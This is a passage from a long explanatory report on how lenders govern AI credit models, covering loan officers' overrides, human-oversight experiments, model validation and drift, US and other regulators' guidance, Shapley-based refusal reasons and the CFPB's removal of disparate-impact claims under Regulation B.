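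Results from the Chinese lender are less encouraging. It let its AI model make credit decisions alone from 2021 until mid-2023, but a cap on interest rates stopped the company from charging enough to cover high risks, and the model rejected too many applicants for the company's growth plans. The company therefore gave the final decision back to loan officers. Chen and colleagues found that the model had recommended refusing 61% of the loans the company approved in 2024.

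Researchers compared the profit from each loan officer's decision with an estimate of what the loan would have earned on the model's terms. On average, the officers' decisions earned less, by about 0.5% of the amount lent. The median difference was close to zero, and the officers did better in 52% of cases. They did better when they used soft information, such as the state of a borrower's supply chain or the likelihood of help from family. They did worse when they had personal connections to the borrower, when they had approved fewer loans than their colleagues, and late on Fridays, when weekly targets were due. Complicated applications and tiredness also hurt their results.

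In July 2024 the company began explicitly counting the default rate of past approvals in officers' evaluations. Soft information then became more valuable and most conflicts of interest did less damage, but complexity and tiredness did more damage. The officers may have been trying to think harder about each case without having more capacity to do so.

The average loss of 0.5% does not measure the full value of having officers. The sample includes only approved loans, so it leaves out any bad loans that the model would have made but the officers stopped. The comparison also relies on an estimate of what the company would have earned by following the model.

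*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic underwriting produced 10.2% higher profits and 6.8% lower default rates than human underwriting. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans but fell behind on risky and complex ones. This is a problem for referral, because lenders tend to refer those cases to people. Chen and colleagues also summarise work by Liu (2022), who used more than 30,000 Chinese loans from 2011 to 2015 and found that a machine-learning model outperformed loan officers. The officers used fewer of the recorded facts and gave too much weight to the most striking ones.

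But those two comparisons set people against a model, and neither tests a reviewer who has the score and then learns something new. Together with the slider experiment, the comparisons suggest that an underwriter should use her 8.4 minutes to look for facts missing from the model's data and leave the rest of the weighing to the model. Prompting her to question the score may also help. In a field experiment by Tian Lu, described in ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically.

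### Whether a reviewer corrects a biased model

Lenders also rely on reviewers to stop a model from treating people unfairly. The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024). The Centre first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up numbers, as a stand-in for job performance. To simulate repaying a loan, each also received 100 units of experimental money, which grew to 300, and decided how much to return to the lender. They returned 108 on average.

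The researchers then trained AI models on the results, with a "generic" and a "fair" version for both hiring and lending. The generic versions used gender and nationality along with age, education, income and an interview score. They strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The fair versions left out gender and nationality, which lowered measured accuracy in the lending task from 91.7% to 84.5%. The researchers did not use a separate test set, so both figures may be too high.

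Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without AI, 474 to use the fair version and 477 to use the generic one. The AI graded each applicant overall and on each characteristic. The researchers told people using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each banker whatever one of their chosen borrowers had returned, and each HR employee according to how many sums one of their chosen workers had solved.

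The professionals followed the AI's advice in about 55% of cases, compared with the 50% expected from tossing a coin. They followed the fair and generic versions equally often. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following the AI, but the groups with AI earned no more than the group without it.

| Advice | Effect on gender | Effect on nationality |
|---|---|---|
| None | Choices favoured women | Choices favoured Germans |
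| Fair AI | The bias against men disappeared | No reduction in bias |
| Generic AI | Choices favoured men | Choices favoured Germans |

The researchers thought people might show automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. They concluded that the professionals instead showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject advice even when it would help. Yet the generic AI still shifted choices towards men, even though people had been warned about it and often ignored its advice. Frequent overrides are therefore not evidence that a lender's reviewers are removing a model's bias.

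Before the task, the researchers had asked the professionals which kinds of applicant they each favoured. These preferences also affected their choices, about as strongly with either AI as without one, so the fair version did not stop people from acting on them.

The experiment's design limits what we can conclude from it about credit. The professionals saw the same six characteristics as the generic AI and could not ask for more, so they had no chance to supply a missing fact. They also chose between pairs of strangers for small sums, while an underwriter judges one applicant at a time and may have to defend the decision to her manager. Still, the results are a reason to be wary of reviews in which the person sees only what the model saw.

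In follow-up interviews and workshops, 13 of the participants discussed how they make decisions at work. They tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness, and they wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. They also complained that they never learned how their decisions turned out. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases.

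### How an AI's authority affects human effort

Even a reviewer with enough time has to want to investigate. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) extends Aghion and Tirole's model of authority to this problem. The AI has probability E of identifying the best choice for the lender. The reviewer has probability e of finding out which choice she prefers, and raising e takes more effort. The decision follows the answer of whichever one has authority, or the other's answer if the one with authority has none.

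If the AI has authority, the reviewer's work matters only when the AI has no answer. If she has authority, her work also matters when the AI does have one, because she may prefer something else. Let b be her benefit from her preferred choice, and β the share of that benefit she would get from the AI's choice. She works until the cost of a little more effort equals what she expects to gain from it:

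AI has authority: marginal cost of effort = (1 − E) × b

Reviewer has authority: marginal cost of effort = (1 − E × β) × b

Since β is at most 1, she works at least as hard with authority as without it. She also works less as the AI improves, even if she makes the final decision.

In a numerical example where b = 1 and the cost of effort is e²/2, e equals the right-hand side of each equation. Suppose the AI's choice gives the reviewer half her possible benefit (β = 0.5), and the reviewer's choice gives the lender 90% of its best result.

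| AI finds an answer | Who has authority | Reviewer finds an answer | Lender's result (best possible = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | AI | 50% | 0.73 |
| 50% | Reviewer | 75% | 0.80 |
| 80% | AI | 20% | 0.84 |
| 80% | Reviewer | 60% | 0.86 |
| 90% | AI | 10% | 0.91 |
| 90% | Reviewer | 55% | 0.90 |

With these numbers, the lender should leave authority with the reviewer until the AI finds an answer in about 88% of cases. A mediocre AI can leave the lender worse off than having no AI. Without one, this reviewer would always find an answer and the lender would get 0.90, more than in either row with a 50% AI. This is an extreme case, since few real reviewers find an answer every time. Athey and colleagues show more generally that a lender may prefer a less reliable AI if a better one would make people much less diligent. They also find that, under some conditions, the lender would benefit from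 using an AI whose choices the reviewer dislikes, because she would work harder to avoid them.

The theoretical model leaves out professional pride and the fear of being blamed. The Joint Research Centre's participants also ignored their AI far too often to support the claim that people always defer. But the model does explain why a lender that reverses most overrides weakens its own reviews. A lender could ask the reviewer to write down her own view before she sees the score, though that would use up some of the 8.4 minutes.

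### The doubts of 2026

Regulators have also begun to question how much these reviews can achieve. In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reported in May on the views of executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. The executives suggested that it was more important for firms to retain overall accountability than to have a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what a system produces.

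Participants at the Bank of England's roundtables said that agentic AI also challenged the idea of a human in the loop. An agent could complete many steps before anyone sees the result. But members of the AI Consortium, a forum co-chaired by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority, still included human checks among the ways to make generative AI explainable, along with adversarial testing and records that auditors can follow (*Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes*, 2026).

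The FSB's sound practices identify six forms of human oversight, according to the law firm Freshfields. At one end, a person directly approves every decision. In others, AI assists people, or people step in only for exceptions. Firms should choose based on factors such as how much is at stake and how well they can explain the system.

For credit, the officials are right about errors that affect many applicants. If the model's PDs are four percentage points too low for applicants in one region, an underwriter who sees their files one by one is unlikely to notice, and she never sees the 800 a day whom the software approves or refuses by itself. Someone has to look for such errors in the records of all 1,000. But those records won't show that a particular applicant has severance pay to live on until his pension starts. A reviewer can find that out, so the lender still needs her for cases where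 such a fact could change the decision.

### When a reviewer can fairly answer for the decision

A lender can fairly hold an underwriter responsible for a referred loan if she could obtain relevant facts that the model lacked and had time to use them. She must also have known which facts the score already included, and been free to approve or refuse the loan without harming her pay or prospects. Under those conditions, she is at fault if she ignored a bank statement that contradicted the application or invented a reason for an override.

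A reviewer should answer for how she investigated and reasoned, not for every default. If she finds good evidence that lowers an applicant's probability of default from 18% to 12%, lending becomes sensible, but about one in eight such borrowers will still default.

Her record over many loans is a better test. The lender needs about 400 applicants whom she approved at a score of 18% to tell whether they actually default at a rate of 14%. If she approves eight a day, that takes 50 working days, and the lender must then wait up to three years to see who defaults. It will never learn whether the people she refused would have repaid. In the meantime, it can check whether her reasons contain new facts and whether different reviewers reach similar decisions on the same files.

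If a reviewer has 8.4 minutes for a review, sees only the model's own inputs and has to explain every disagreement with the score to a manager, the lender can hold her responsible for following the procedure. The people who chose the model, the range of scores referred for review and the number of reviewers remain responsible for the decision. Züger and colleagues warn against adding a person to an automated process mainly to have someone to hold liable.

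## Credit risk teams: owning, validating and monitoring the model

The credit risk team supplies both the score and the range of scores that sends a case to a reviewer. Its developers build the model, its validators test whether it is sound and works for its stated use, and its analysts monitor how it performs afterwards. Most of these people can describe their own job precisely, but it is harder to find whoever decided how many good applicants the lender should turn away to avoid one bad loan.

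### Seven stages and their owners

Job titles differ between lenders, but the life of a model at a medium-sized bank often looks like this:

| Stage | Who usually answers for it | What can go missing before the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Head of consumer lending, as model owner | What the lender will do with the score |
| Development | Head of credit modelling | Choices that developers made in the program code and never wrote down |
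| Validation | Head of model validation | A test of the cut-offs as well as the score |
| Approval | Chief risk officer or a model committee | The number of good applicants the lender will refuse |
| Use | Head of consumer lending | A check when staff apply the score to a second product |
| Monitoring | Credit risk analysts | Someone with a duty to act on a bad report |
| Change | Head of credit modelling | Validation, if developers call the new version a minor update |

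The model owner answers for how the lender uses the model and how well it performs. US bank supervisors' 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, generally made business units responsible for the risk of the models they used. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 26-2). The agencies consider it sound practice for a bank to name the individuals responsible for each key activity, from development to monitoring, but they let the bank choose which departments those people come from.

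They also recommend starting with a clear statement of purpose. For the example lender, a useful one would be "to estimate the chance of default within three years on personal loans, so that the software can approve, refer or refuse". If the credit card team later wants to set card limits with the same score, a validator can point to this sentence and ask for new tests. She would have no such basis for asking if the statement said only "better risk prediction".

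The cut-offs are easily left out of every stage. Finance supplied the gain of 1,200 and the loss of 6,000, credit risk proposed 12% and 20%, and senior management approved them. A US bank might argue that its cut-offs lie outside model risk management. The agencies' definition of a model excludes rule-based processes with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, and "refuse above 20%" looks like such a rule. The argument is weak for this lender because its cut-offs come from a break-even formula, but a bank that copied its cut-off from a competitor could make it credibly.

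One person should own both the cut-offs and the two money figures. The chief risk officer is the obvious candidate, but his view is one-sided because his reports to the board include defaults, while wrongly refused applicants aren't reported anywhere. Both kinds of mistake affect the head of consumer lending, though she notices missing sales sooner than losses. A workable arrangement is to make her the owner and give the chief risk officer a veto.

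### How a training setting becomes credit policy

To train a model, a computer adjusts it until some measure of error on past loans is as small as possible. An analyst chooses that measure, and with it a view of which mistakes matter most. In the earlier break-even formula, the lost gain is the cost of refusing a good borrower, so the cut-off depends only on how that cost compares with the cost of a bad loan:

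| Cost of a bad loan compared with a wrong refusal | Implied cut-off |
|---|---|
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice as high | 33.3% |
| Five times as high (this lender's figures) | 16.7% |
| Ten times as high | 9.1% |

An analyst who trains a model to get as many yes-or-no answers right as possible has chosen the first row, perhaps without noticing. Such a model would approve an applicant with a PD of 40%, on whom the lender expects to lose 1,680.

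The example lender's model produces probabilities, which seems to leave the cut-off to management. But defaults are rare in the records, and developers often give them extra weight so that the computer learns more from them. Suppose the developer counts every past default twice. The model then learns from a world with twice as many defaults, and the odds it reports are about twice the true odds:

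Reported PD / (1 − reported PD) = 2 × true PD / (1 − true PD)

An applicant whose true PD is 10% has odds of 0.11 to 1. The model doubles them to 0.22 to 1, which it reports as a PD of 18%. The committee's cut-offs have moved too, though their labels still read 12% and 20%:

| Cut-off the committee approved | True PD at which it now applies |
|---|---|
| Approve below 12% | Approve below 6.4% |
| Refuse above 20% | Refuse above 11.1% |

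An applicant with a true PD of 11.5% should be approved automatically. He now gets a score of 20.6% and is automatically refused, although the lender would expect to earn 372 on his loan. No committee voted for this policy, and members could read all their papers without finding it.

A common test of credit models checks only whether people who defaulted tended to get worse scores than people who repaid. Counting each default twice in training hardly changes that order, so the model passes. The validator has to check, using past loans that the developer kept out of training, whether 18 of every 100 borrowers scored at 18% defaulted. She would find that about ten did. The developer can easily correct this by halving the predicted odds before anyone uses the score. Giving defaults extra weight is reasonable as long as somebody records the weights and undoes their effect.

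Aldridge and Krawciw (2026), in *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance*, argue that firms should review a training objective as strictly as any other risk policy. They write about asset management and fraud detection, and their numerical demonstrations use synthetic data. In one example, a fraud model's developers penalise missed fraud heavily, but nobody reviews the penalty for blocking an honest customer. Lenders have the same problem with the cost of wrongly refusing an applicant, which does not appear in their accounts.

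### What a validator needs

If the validator discovers the doubled defaults two weeks before launch, she will need independence and standing, as well as expertise, to get the model fixed. US supervisors call critical review by people with these qualities *effective challenge*. Under the 2011 guidance, it depended on "incentives, competence, and influence", according to *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a comparison of the old and new texts by the law firm Orrick. The new guidance keeps competence and influence in other words, and replaces incentives with enough independence to stay objective.

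The agencies have also become less particular about how a bank achieves that independence. According to Orrick, SR 11-7 went into detail on separate reporting lines, pay and validators' explicit authority to challenge developers. In SR 26-2, the agencies say the quality of validation depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". They still list misaligned incentives between development and validation groups as a conflict of interest that clear roles should address.

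There is a decent case for the change. A bank can follow every rule about reporting lines and still have a validator who can't read the model's code. A small bank may employ only two people who can, and they may work side by side. Banks had also complained that examiners applied the old guidance more rigidly than intended.

A validator may find a problem that would delay a model's launch. If the head of modelling sets the validator's bonus and has promised the model by the end of the quarter, the validator has a personal reason to call the problem minor. Outsiders can check whom a validator reports to more easily than they can judge how rigorous the validation is. I would keep validators' reporting line separate from the modelling team's wherever a bank has enough staff.

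 The OCC's separate standards for large national banks, described earlier, still define independence by reporting lines.

Validators also have to judge whether the model's design makes sense, which the agencies call conceptual soundness. With the scorecard, a validator could ask why a missed payment lowered the score by 20 points and expect a reason. The new model's several hundred trees have no theory behind them to examine. In SR 26-2 the agencies accept that for some models "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models may be more practical. For example, the validator could change the applicant's missed payment to a clean record, run the model again and see how far his PD falls. She could also read the files of applicants whom the old scorecard and the new model rate very differently. These tests show how the model behaves and may expose an absurd result, but they give her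 less reason to trust it in conditions that the past loans don't cover.

Banks should generally validate a model before first use, but the agencies allow exceptions, such as "an urgent business need". In those cases, the bank should explain the model's limitations to the people concerned and consider controls such as closer monitoring or a cap on use. The example lender might restrict an unvalidated model to 50 loans a day. The 2011 guidance also let banks use a model before full validation if they lacked the data for it. Urgency is a looser standard, because people usually see their own needs as urgent. The agencies don't specify who decides whether a need qualifies, so a bank would do well to give that decision to someone other than the model's owner.

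### Drift and the long wait for defaults

After launch, the model stays the same while borrowers and the economy change. Analysts call the resulting loss of accuracy "drift". Sometimes the applicants change, for instance when the lender starts advertising on a price-comparison site and attracts people with short credit histories. At other times, applicants look the same on paper but repay differently. If rents rise, for example, a tenant with the same income has less left to repay a loan.

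Analysts can spot a change in applicants within days. A common measure, the population stability index, compares the share of applicants in each band of scores now with the share when developers built the model:

PSI = sum over all bands of (share now − share then) × ln(share now / share then)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose that 60% of applicants used to score below 12%, while 20% fell in the referral range and 20% scored above it. Now the shares are 50%, 22% and 28%. The three terms are 0.018, 0.002 and 0.027, for a total of 0.047. A common rule of thumb is that anything below 0.1 is stable. Yet out of 1,000 applicants a day, the software now refuses 280 instead of 200. Narrower bands would raise the index somewhat, but an analyst should also look at the number of refusals.

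A change in how people repay takes much longer to appear. This lender records a default when a borrower is 90 days late. The first instalment falls due a month after the money goes out, so nobody can default in the first four months. Take borrowers scored at 18%, of whom 11% should default within a year, and suppose their true risk has risen by a third. The last column gives the number of loans at which the gap is twice the usual random variation:

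| Time since the loan | Defaults per 100 loans if the model is right | Actual defaults per 100 loans | Loans needed to see the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3 | 4 | About 1,160 |
| 1 year | 11 | 14.7 | About 290 |
| 3 years | 18 | 24 | About 160 |

The lender can check the model early, when it has many loans but only weak evidence, or keep lending while it waits for better evidence. At 600 automatic approvals a day, it would make about 150,000 more loans during a one-year wait.

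Missed first payments appear sooner than defaults, and overrides appear sooner still. If underwriters suddenly start refusing tenants whom the score favours, they may have noticed the higher rents in bank statements a year before the defaults occur. SR 11-7 discussed override analysis, but Orrick lists that discussion among the passages the agencies dropped. Banks can still analyse overrides, and they should do so for credit models.

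Errors are harder to find when the model overestimates risk. Suppose the model includes an economic index, and a brief rise in unemployment adds 0.3 to every applicant's total, s. An applicant with a true PD of 9.5% now scores 12.4% and is sent for review. Another with a true PD of 16% scores 20.5% and is refused by the software. Approvals fall although nobody has changed a cut-off. Origination staff will complain first, because their pay depends on volume. The credit risk team sees fewer defaults and may conclude that the model is doing well. Neither side can prove its case, because the refused applicants never got a loan to repay.

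The lender could settle the argument by lending to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. If the scores are right, each loan to an applicant with a PD of 22% loses 384 on average, so 100 of them would lose 38,400. The consumer lending business would bear that loss for a test that informs the credit risk team, so it probably won't happen unless senior management budgets for it.

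When analysts find drift, developers can retrain the model or apply an overlay, a manual adjustment to its results. An overlay that adds three percentage points to every PD sends an applicant with a PD of 10% to a reviewer, just as lowering the first cut-off from 12% to 9% would. Whoever owns the cut-offs should therefore approve overlays too, even when they look like technical corrections.

Frequent retraining creates a different gap. Aldridge and Krawciw point out that traditional validation assumes a model behaves consistently between reviews. If a lender retrains its model every month but validates it once a year, it decides loans with 11 of the 12 versions before any validator has examined them. Monthly retraining may still be the better choice when the economy is changing quickly, but validators then have to test the retraining procedure and limit how far a new version may differ from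 the last.

### Who has to follow the guidance

The agencies state in SR 26-2 that failure to comply with it "will not result in supervisory criticism". In a footnote, they keep the power to act against violations of law and against unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk. An examiner who sees that nobody validated the example lender's model therefore can't criticise the bank merely for departing from the guidance. The examiner must show that the omission broke a law or made the bank unsafe, which is easier once the bank has suffered losses.

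The OCC had already moved in this direction in October 2025, when it announced that it would not give a bank negative feedback solely for how often or how broadly it validated its models (ABA Banking Journal, *OCC to ease examination, licensing requirements for community banks*, 2025). It also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring models in April 2026, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC bulletin that accompanied the new guidance. The new guidance has no separate section on credit scoring.

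The agencies expect SR 26-2 to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets, up from an earlier threshold of $1 billion. A bank with $5 billion would now usually fall outside that group, unless it uses models so widely, or the models are so complex, that they expose it to significant risk. A bank whose software decides 800 of every 1,000 applications seems to fit that exception, but the bank itself makes the first judgement.

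The agencies also excluded generative and agentic AI from the guidance, calling them "novel and rapidly evolving". They left banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management and said they planned to ask for information on banks' use of AI. *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion column in American Banker, complains that bankers must sort out many of the concerns about AI, especially agentic AI, by themselves. At the example lender, the guidance covers the tree model that scores consumers but not the language model that drafts the memo for the 8 million loan.

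Britain and Canada have taken a different approach. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, made independent validation one of five principles in its supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. It addressed the statement to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital requirements. It expects each of these banks to make a named senior manager accountable for the overall framework, and asks them to consider similar controls for important rule-based methods that don't count as models, which could include a cut-off. Canada's banking supervisor published its final Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect in May 2027. E-23 applies to federally regulated financial institutions of all sizes, in proportion to their risk, and its definition of a model includes AI and machine-learning methods.

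### The OCC's framework for examiners

The OCC returned to generative and agentic AI on 4 November 2026 with Bulletin 2026-54, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which introduced a framework to help examiners assess how banks use these systems. Following an executive order, US agencies now use "super intelligence" for what they previously called artificial intelligence, as Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) explains.

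The OCC's framework for bank examiners creates no new duties. The OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). Departing from the framework is not enough by itself to justify a "matter requiring attention", a formal supervisory finding, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

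The OCC's main principle is that controls should depend more on what could go wrong and how much freedom the system has than on how advanced the technology is. Its examiners may sort AI uses into four tiers based on seven factors. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) lists these as the consequences of a decision, whether the bank can reverse it, the effect on customers or finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, and where the system came from. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes Tier 4, the lowest-risk tier, as covering systems that people control and that expose no customer or financial data. The OCC's examples place AI-assisted underwriting in Tier 2 (high risk) and real-time credit decisions in Tier 1 (critical).

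A tool's risk classification can depend on how the bank describes it. A bank might describe the tool that prepares the machine-tool maker's file as internal drafting assistance, which the OCC uses as an example of a lower-risk activity. But the tool also made the judgement about 400,000 of moving costs that kept the company within its covenant, which is closer to AI-assisted underwriting. Steptoe observes that changing what an agent may do can alter its risk even if the underlying model stays the same, so the bank has to classify the tool again when it gives the tool more to do.

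Such a tool also needs a different testing method, because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The OCC recognises that conventional validation may be insufficient for systems like this, according to National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”*. A single test would probably miss the variation in answers, so a validator could submit the company's accounts 50 times and count how often the tool adds back the 400,000. If it does so 35 times, the company meets its covenant in 35 memos and breaches it in the other 15.

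Because human oversight can lower a bank's assessment of risk, a bank has a reason to add a reviewer in name only. The OCC anticipates this and wants oversight to be substantive, whether a person approves each action beforehand or monitors the system and can step in. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and authority to reject, change or stop what the system does, and large volumes of approvals or too little time to intervene may undermine oversight. An examiner who took this seriously would ask how the example lender's reviewers handle 50 cases a day at 8.4 minutes each. Crowell & Moring suggest that records of approvals and interventions can help a bank answer.

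However, the OCC considers the framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems, and leaves older kinds of model under the April guidance. The OCC's fullest account of what a reviewer needs therefore applies least to the tree model, even though that is the model whose scores the reviewers see.

On 23 November, Better Markets, a financial regulation advocacy group, objected in a release carried by Targeted News Service that the OCC had left borrowers behind and missed key aspects of risk management. The group says the OCC ignores fair-lending risks when algorithms deny credit without clear reasons, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026).

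Legal 500 reports that the OCC's explainability factor covers whether a bank can trace a result to a rationale good enough for adverse action notices, the statements of specific reasons that US law requires when a lender refuses credit. The OCC also says that using AI leaves a bank's legal obligations unchanged. But a refused applicant cannot enforce an examiner's checklist. The April guidance offers applicants little more, because the agencies define model risk by its financial consequences and give only the bank's own losses, reporting errors and poor decisions as examples. An applicant whom the software refuses at 21% has to rely on consumer credit and discrimination law.

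## Compliance teams: giving reasons and testing for discrimination

When a lender refuses an applicant, its compliance team has to make sure the applicant gets a lawful explanation. The team did not build the model and usually can't read its code. It gets the reasons from the credit risk team as a list of codes and turns them into sentences that the lender sends out as fact. The compliance team also has to check that the lender does not discriminate, and for this it again depends on a model whose inputs may all look harmless.

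### What a refusal letter must contain

In the United States, the duty to give reasons comes from the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), passed in 1974, and Regulation B, which sets out the detailed rules. A lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving a completed application. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives the specific reasons or tells the applicant that they can ask for them. Section 1002.9 of the regulation requires the lender to give the principal reasons, and it can't just write that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

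Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons a lender gives must be factors it actually considered or scored. The lender must include every principal reason, even one the applicant would find odd (the commentary's example is the age of a car). It doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, and the commentary says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

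The commentary also covers cases like that of the example applicant, whose score of 18% sent him to an underwriter. If an application falls into a "gray band" and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from both the scoring system and the person's own assessment. An underwriter who writes only "declined, PD 18%" therefore hasn't given compliance the reasons from their own assessment.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, published two circulars on how these rules apply to complicated models. In 2022 it told lenders that they could not excuse a missing or vague reason by saying their technology was too opaque. In 2023 it added that they could not tick the nearest box on the bureau's sample form if no box described the real reason. The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents.

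The duty to give reasons is still in force, because the circulars only interpreted section 1002.9 and the bureau did not change that section when it amended Regulation B in 2026. The CFPB's guide to the regulation, *12 CFR Part 1002*, still lists adverse action among its topics. A compliance officer who disagrees with the modelling team can no longer rely on the circulars, but she can still cite the commentary.

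### Turning 18% into reasons

With the old scorecard, compliance could read the reasons off the sheet of points. With several hundred trees it needs a second program, which divides the score among the facts that produced it. For the example applicant, the program starts from the average applicant and gives this account:

| Step | Change in percentage points | PD so far |
|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (the baseline) | | 8% |
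| High card balances | +6 | 14% |
| Irregular deposits | +4 | 18% |
| Short time in his job | +3 | 21% |
| Long credit history | −3 | 18% |

The last line combines his one missed payment with the length of his history, which outweighs it. Since that line helped him, it can't be a reason for refusal. The notice would list his card balances, irregular deposits and time in the job, plus whatever the underwriter found.

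These figures look like measurements, but the program needs a rule to produce them, because the facts interact inside the trees. Suppose that high card balances alone would raise the PD from 8% to 12%, and irregular deposits alone would raise it from 8% to 10%. Both together raise it to 18%, which is four points more than the separate effects add up to. If the program adds the balances first, they account for 4 points and the deposits for 6. In the other order, the deposits account for 2 and the balances for 8. A common solution is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the gains of cooperation between players in a game. It takes the average over the possible orders:

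Card balances = ½ × [(12 − 8) + (18 − 10)] = 6

Irregular deposits = ½ × [(10 − 8) + (18 − 12)] = 4

The Shapley value splits the four extra points evenly. This convention is sensible, but no fact about the model or the applicant makes an even split correct.

Someone also has to decide what counts as one factor. For example, "card balances" might combine two inputs, the total owed and the share of the limits used, each contributing 3 points. If the program lists them separately, irregular deposits move to the top of the letter.

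The choice of baseline matters even more. Suppose the lender compares him with people it barely approved, whose average PD is 11%. These people also tend to have high card balances, which add 5 points to their PD, and longer credit histories than average, which subtract 2 points.

| | Compared with all applicants | Compared with people just approved |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 8% | 11% |
| High card balances | +6 | +1 |
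| Irregular deposits | +4 | +4 |
| Short time in his job | +3 | +3 |
| Long credit history | −3 | −1 |
| His score | 18% | 18% |

Card balances have gone from the main reason to the smallest, so a letter that gave only two reasons would not mention them. The commentary allows lenders to choose reasons using either comparison, or another method that produces substantially similar results. Two lenders using the same model could therefore send this man different letters and both comply.

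The second comparison is probably more useful to him, since it shows how he differs from people who got the loan. The lender should choose one comparison in advance and use it for every applicant. Otherwise staff could pick whichever comparison hides an embarrassing reason.

### Faithful to the model, misleading about the applicant

Suppose the applicant reads that his card balances were the main problem and pays them down to the average. Judging by the table, this would lower his score by 6 points to 12%. But the model would score him at 10%, because the extra risk from combining high balances with irregular deposits would also disappear. The software would then approve him automatically. The Shapley value divides up the score he got and does not predict his score after a change.

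The model's score can also fail to reflect the applicant's actual circumstances. People with irregular deposits default more often, perhaps because many of them have unstable work, so the model gives them lower scores. But this applicant might be a nurse with a permanent job whose deposits are irregular because he is also paid for night shifts at a second hospital. "Irregular deposits" would then correctly explain his score but be misleading about his finances. If he borrowed from his brother to pay off the cards, his score would improve although he owed as much as before. And if the deposit figure is wrong, the notice will accurately report what the model relied on, even though that information is false.

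Compliance can check part of this without reading any code. For a sample of refusals, it can ask the credit risk team to repeat the validator's test by setting each stated factor to its baseline value and running the model again. If the score hardly changes, something may be wrong with the explanation program. The check is especially useful where a lender takes its reasons from a simpler model built to imitate the real one, because those reasons explain the simpler model's scores rather than the real model's.

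Even a perfect result would show only that the letter matches the model. It is still the underwriter's job to read the bank statements and find out about the night shifts.

### Whether unintended discrimination still counts

Discrimination law distinguishes between disparate treatment, where a lender treats people differently because of a protected characteristic such as race or sex, and disparate impact, where a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. Machine learning makes disparate impact harder to rule out by reading a list of inputs, because a model can find combinations of address, employer and spending that correlate with race even when race is not an input.

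Testing for discrimination usually starts with a ratio of approval rates. If a lender approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 40 of every 100 Black applicants, the ratio is 40 / 60, or 0.67. Many practitioners treat anything below 0.8 as a warning, a benchmark borrowed from US employment law. The lender can answer that its score predicts default and that it needs such a score. Someone challenging the lender can then reply that a different model would meet that need with a smaller gap in approval rates.

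Regulation B recognised these claims from 1977, under the name "effects test". The CFPB removed them in a final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (CFPB, 2026), published on 22 April 2026. The amended regulation states that ECOA does not provide for the effects test. A neutral criterion now breaks the rule only if it works as a proxy for a protected characteristic and someone designed or applied it intending to help or harm people on that basis.

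The bureau's case rests mainly on the wording of ECOA, which prohibits discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other characteristics. ECOA has no phrase like "otherwise adversely affect", which the Supreme Court relied on when it allowed disparate-impact claims under an employment law. The bureau also worried that lenders were considering protected characteristics when they wrote their policies, just to avoid liability.

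Most of the roughly 64,500 comments the bureau received came from individuals, and most commenters opposed the change. Critics cited a 1976 Senate report in which Congress's drafters said courts and agencies could consider the effects of a lender's practices. They also noted that the Supreme Court read one section of the Fair Housing Act to cover disparate impact, even though that section doesn't mention effects. The bureau replied that a neighbouring exemption in that Act would be pointless if the Act didn't cover disparate impact, and that ECOA has no similar exemption. The Supreme Court has never decided whether ECOA covers disparate impact. Two federal appeals courts have accepted disparate-impact claims under ECOA, though the bureau says neither analysed the text, and two others have assumed without deciding that such claims exist.

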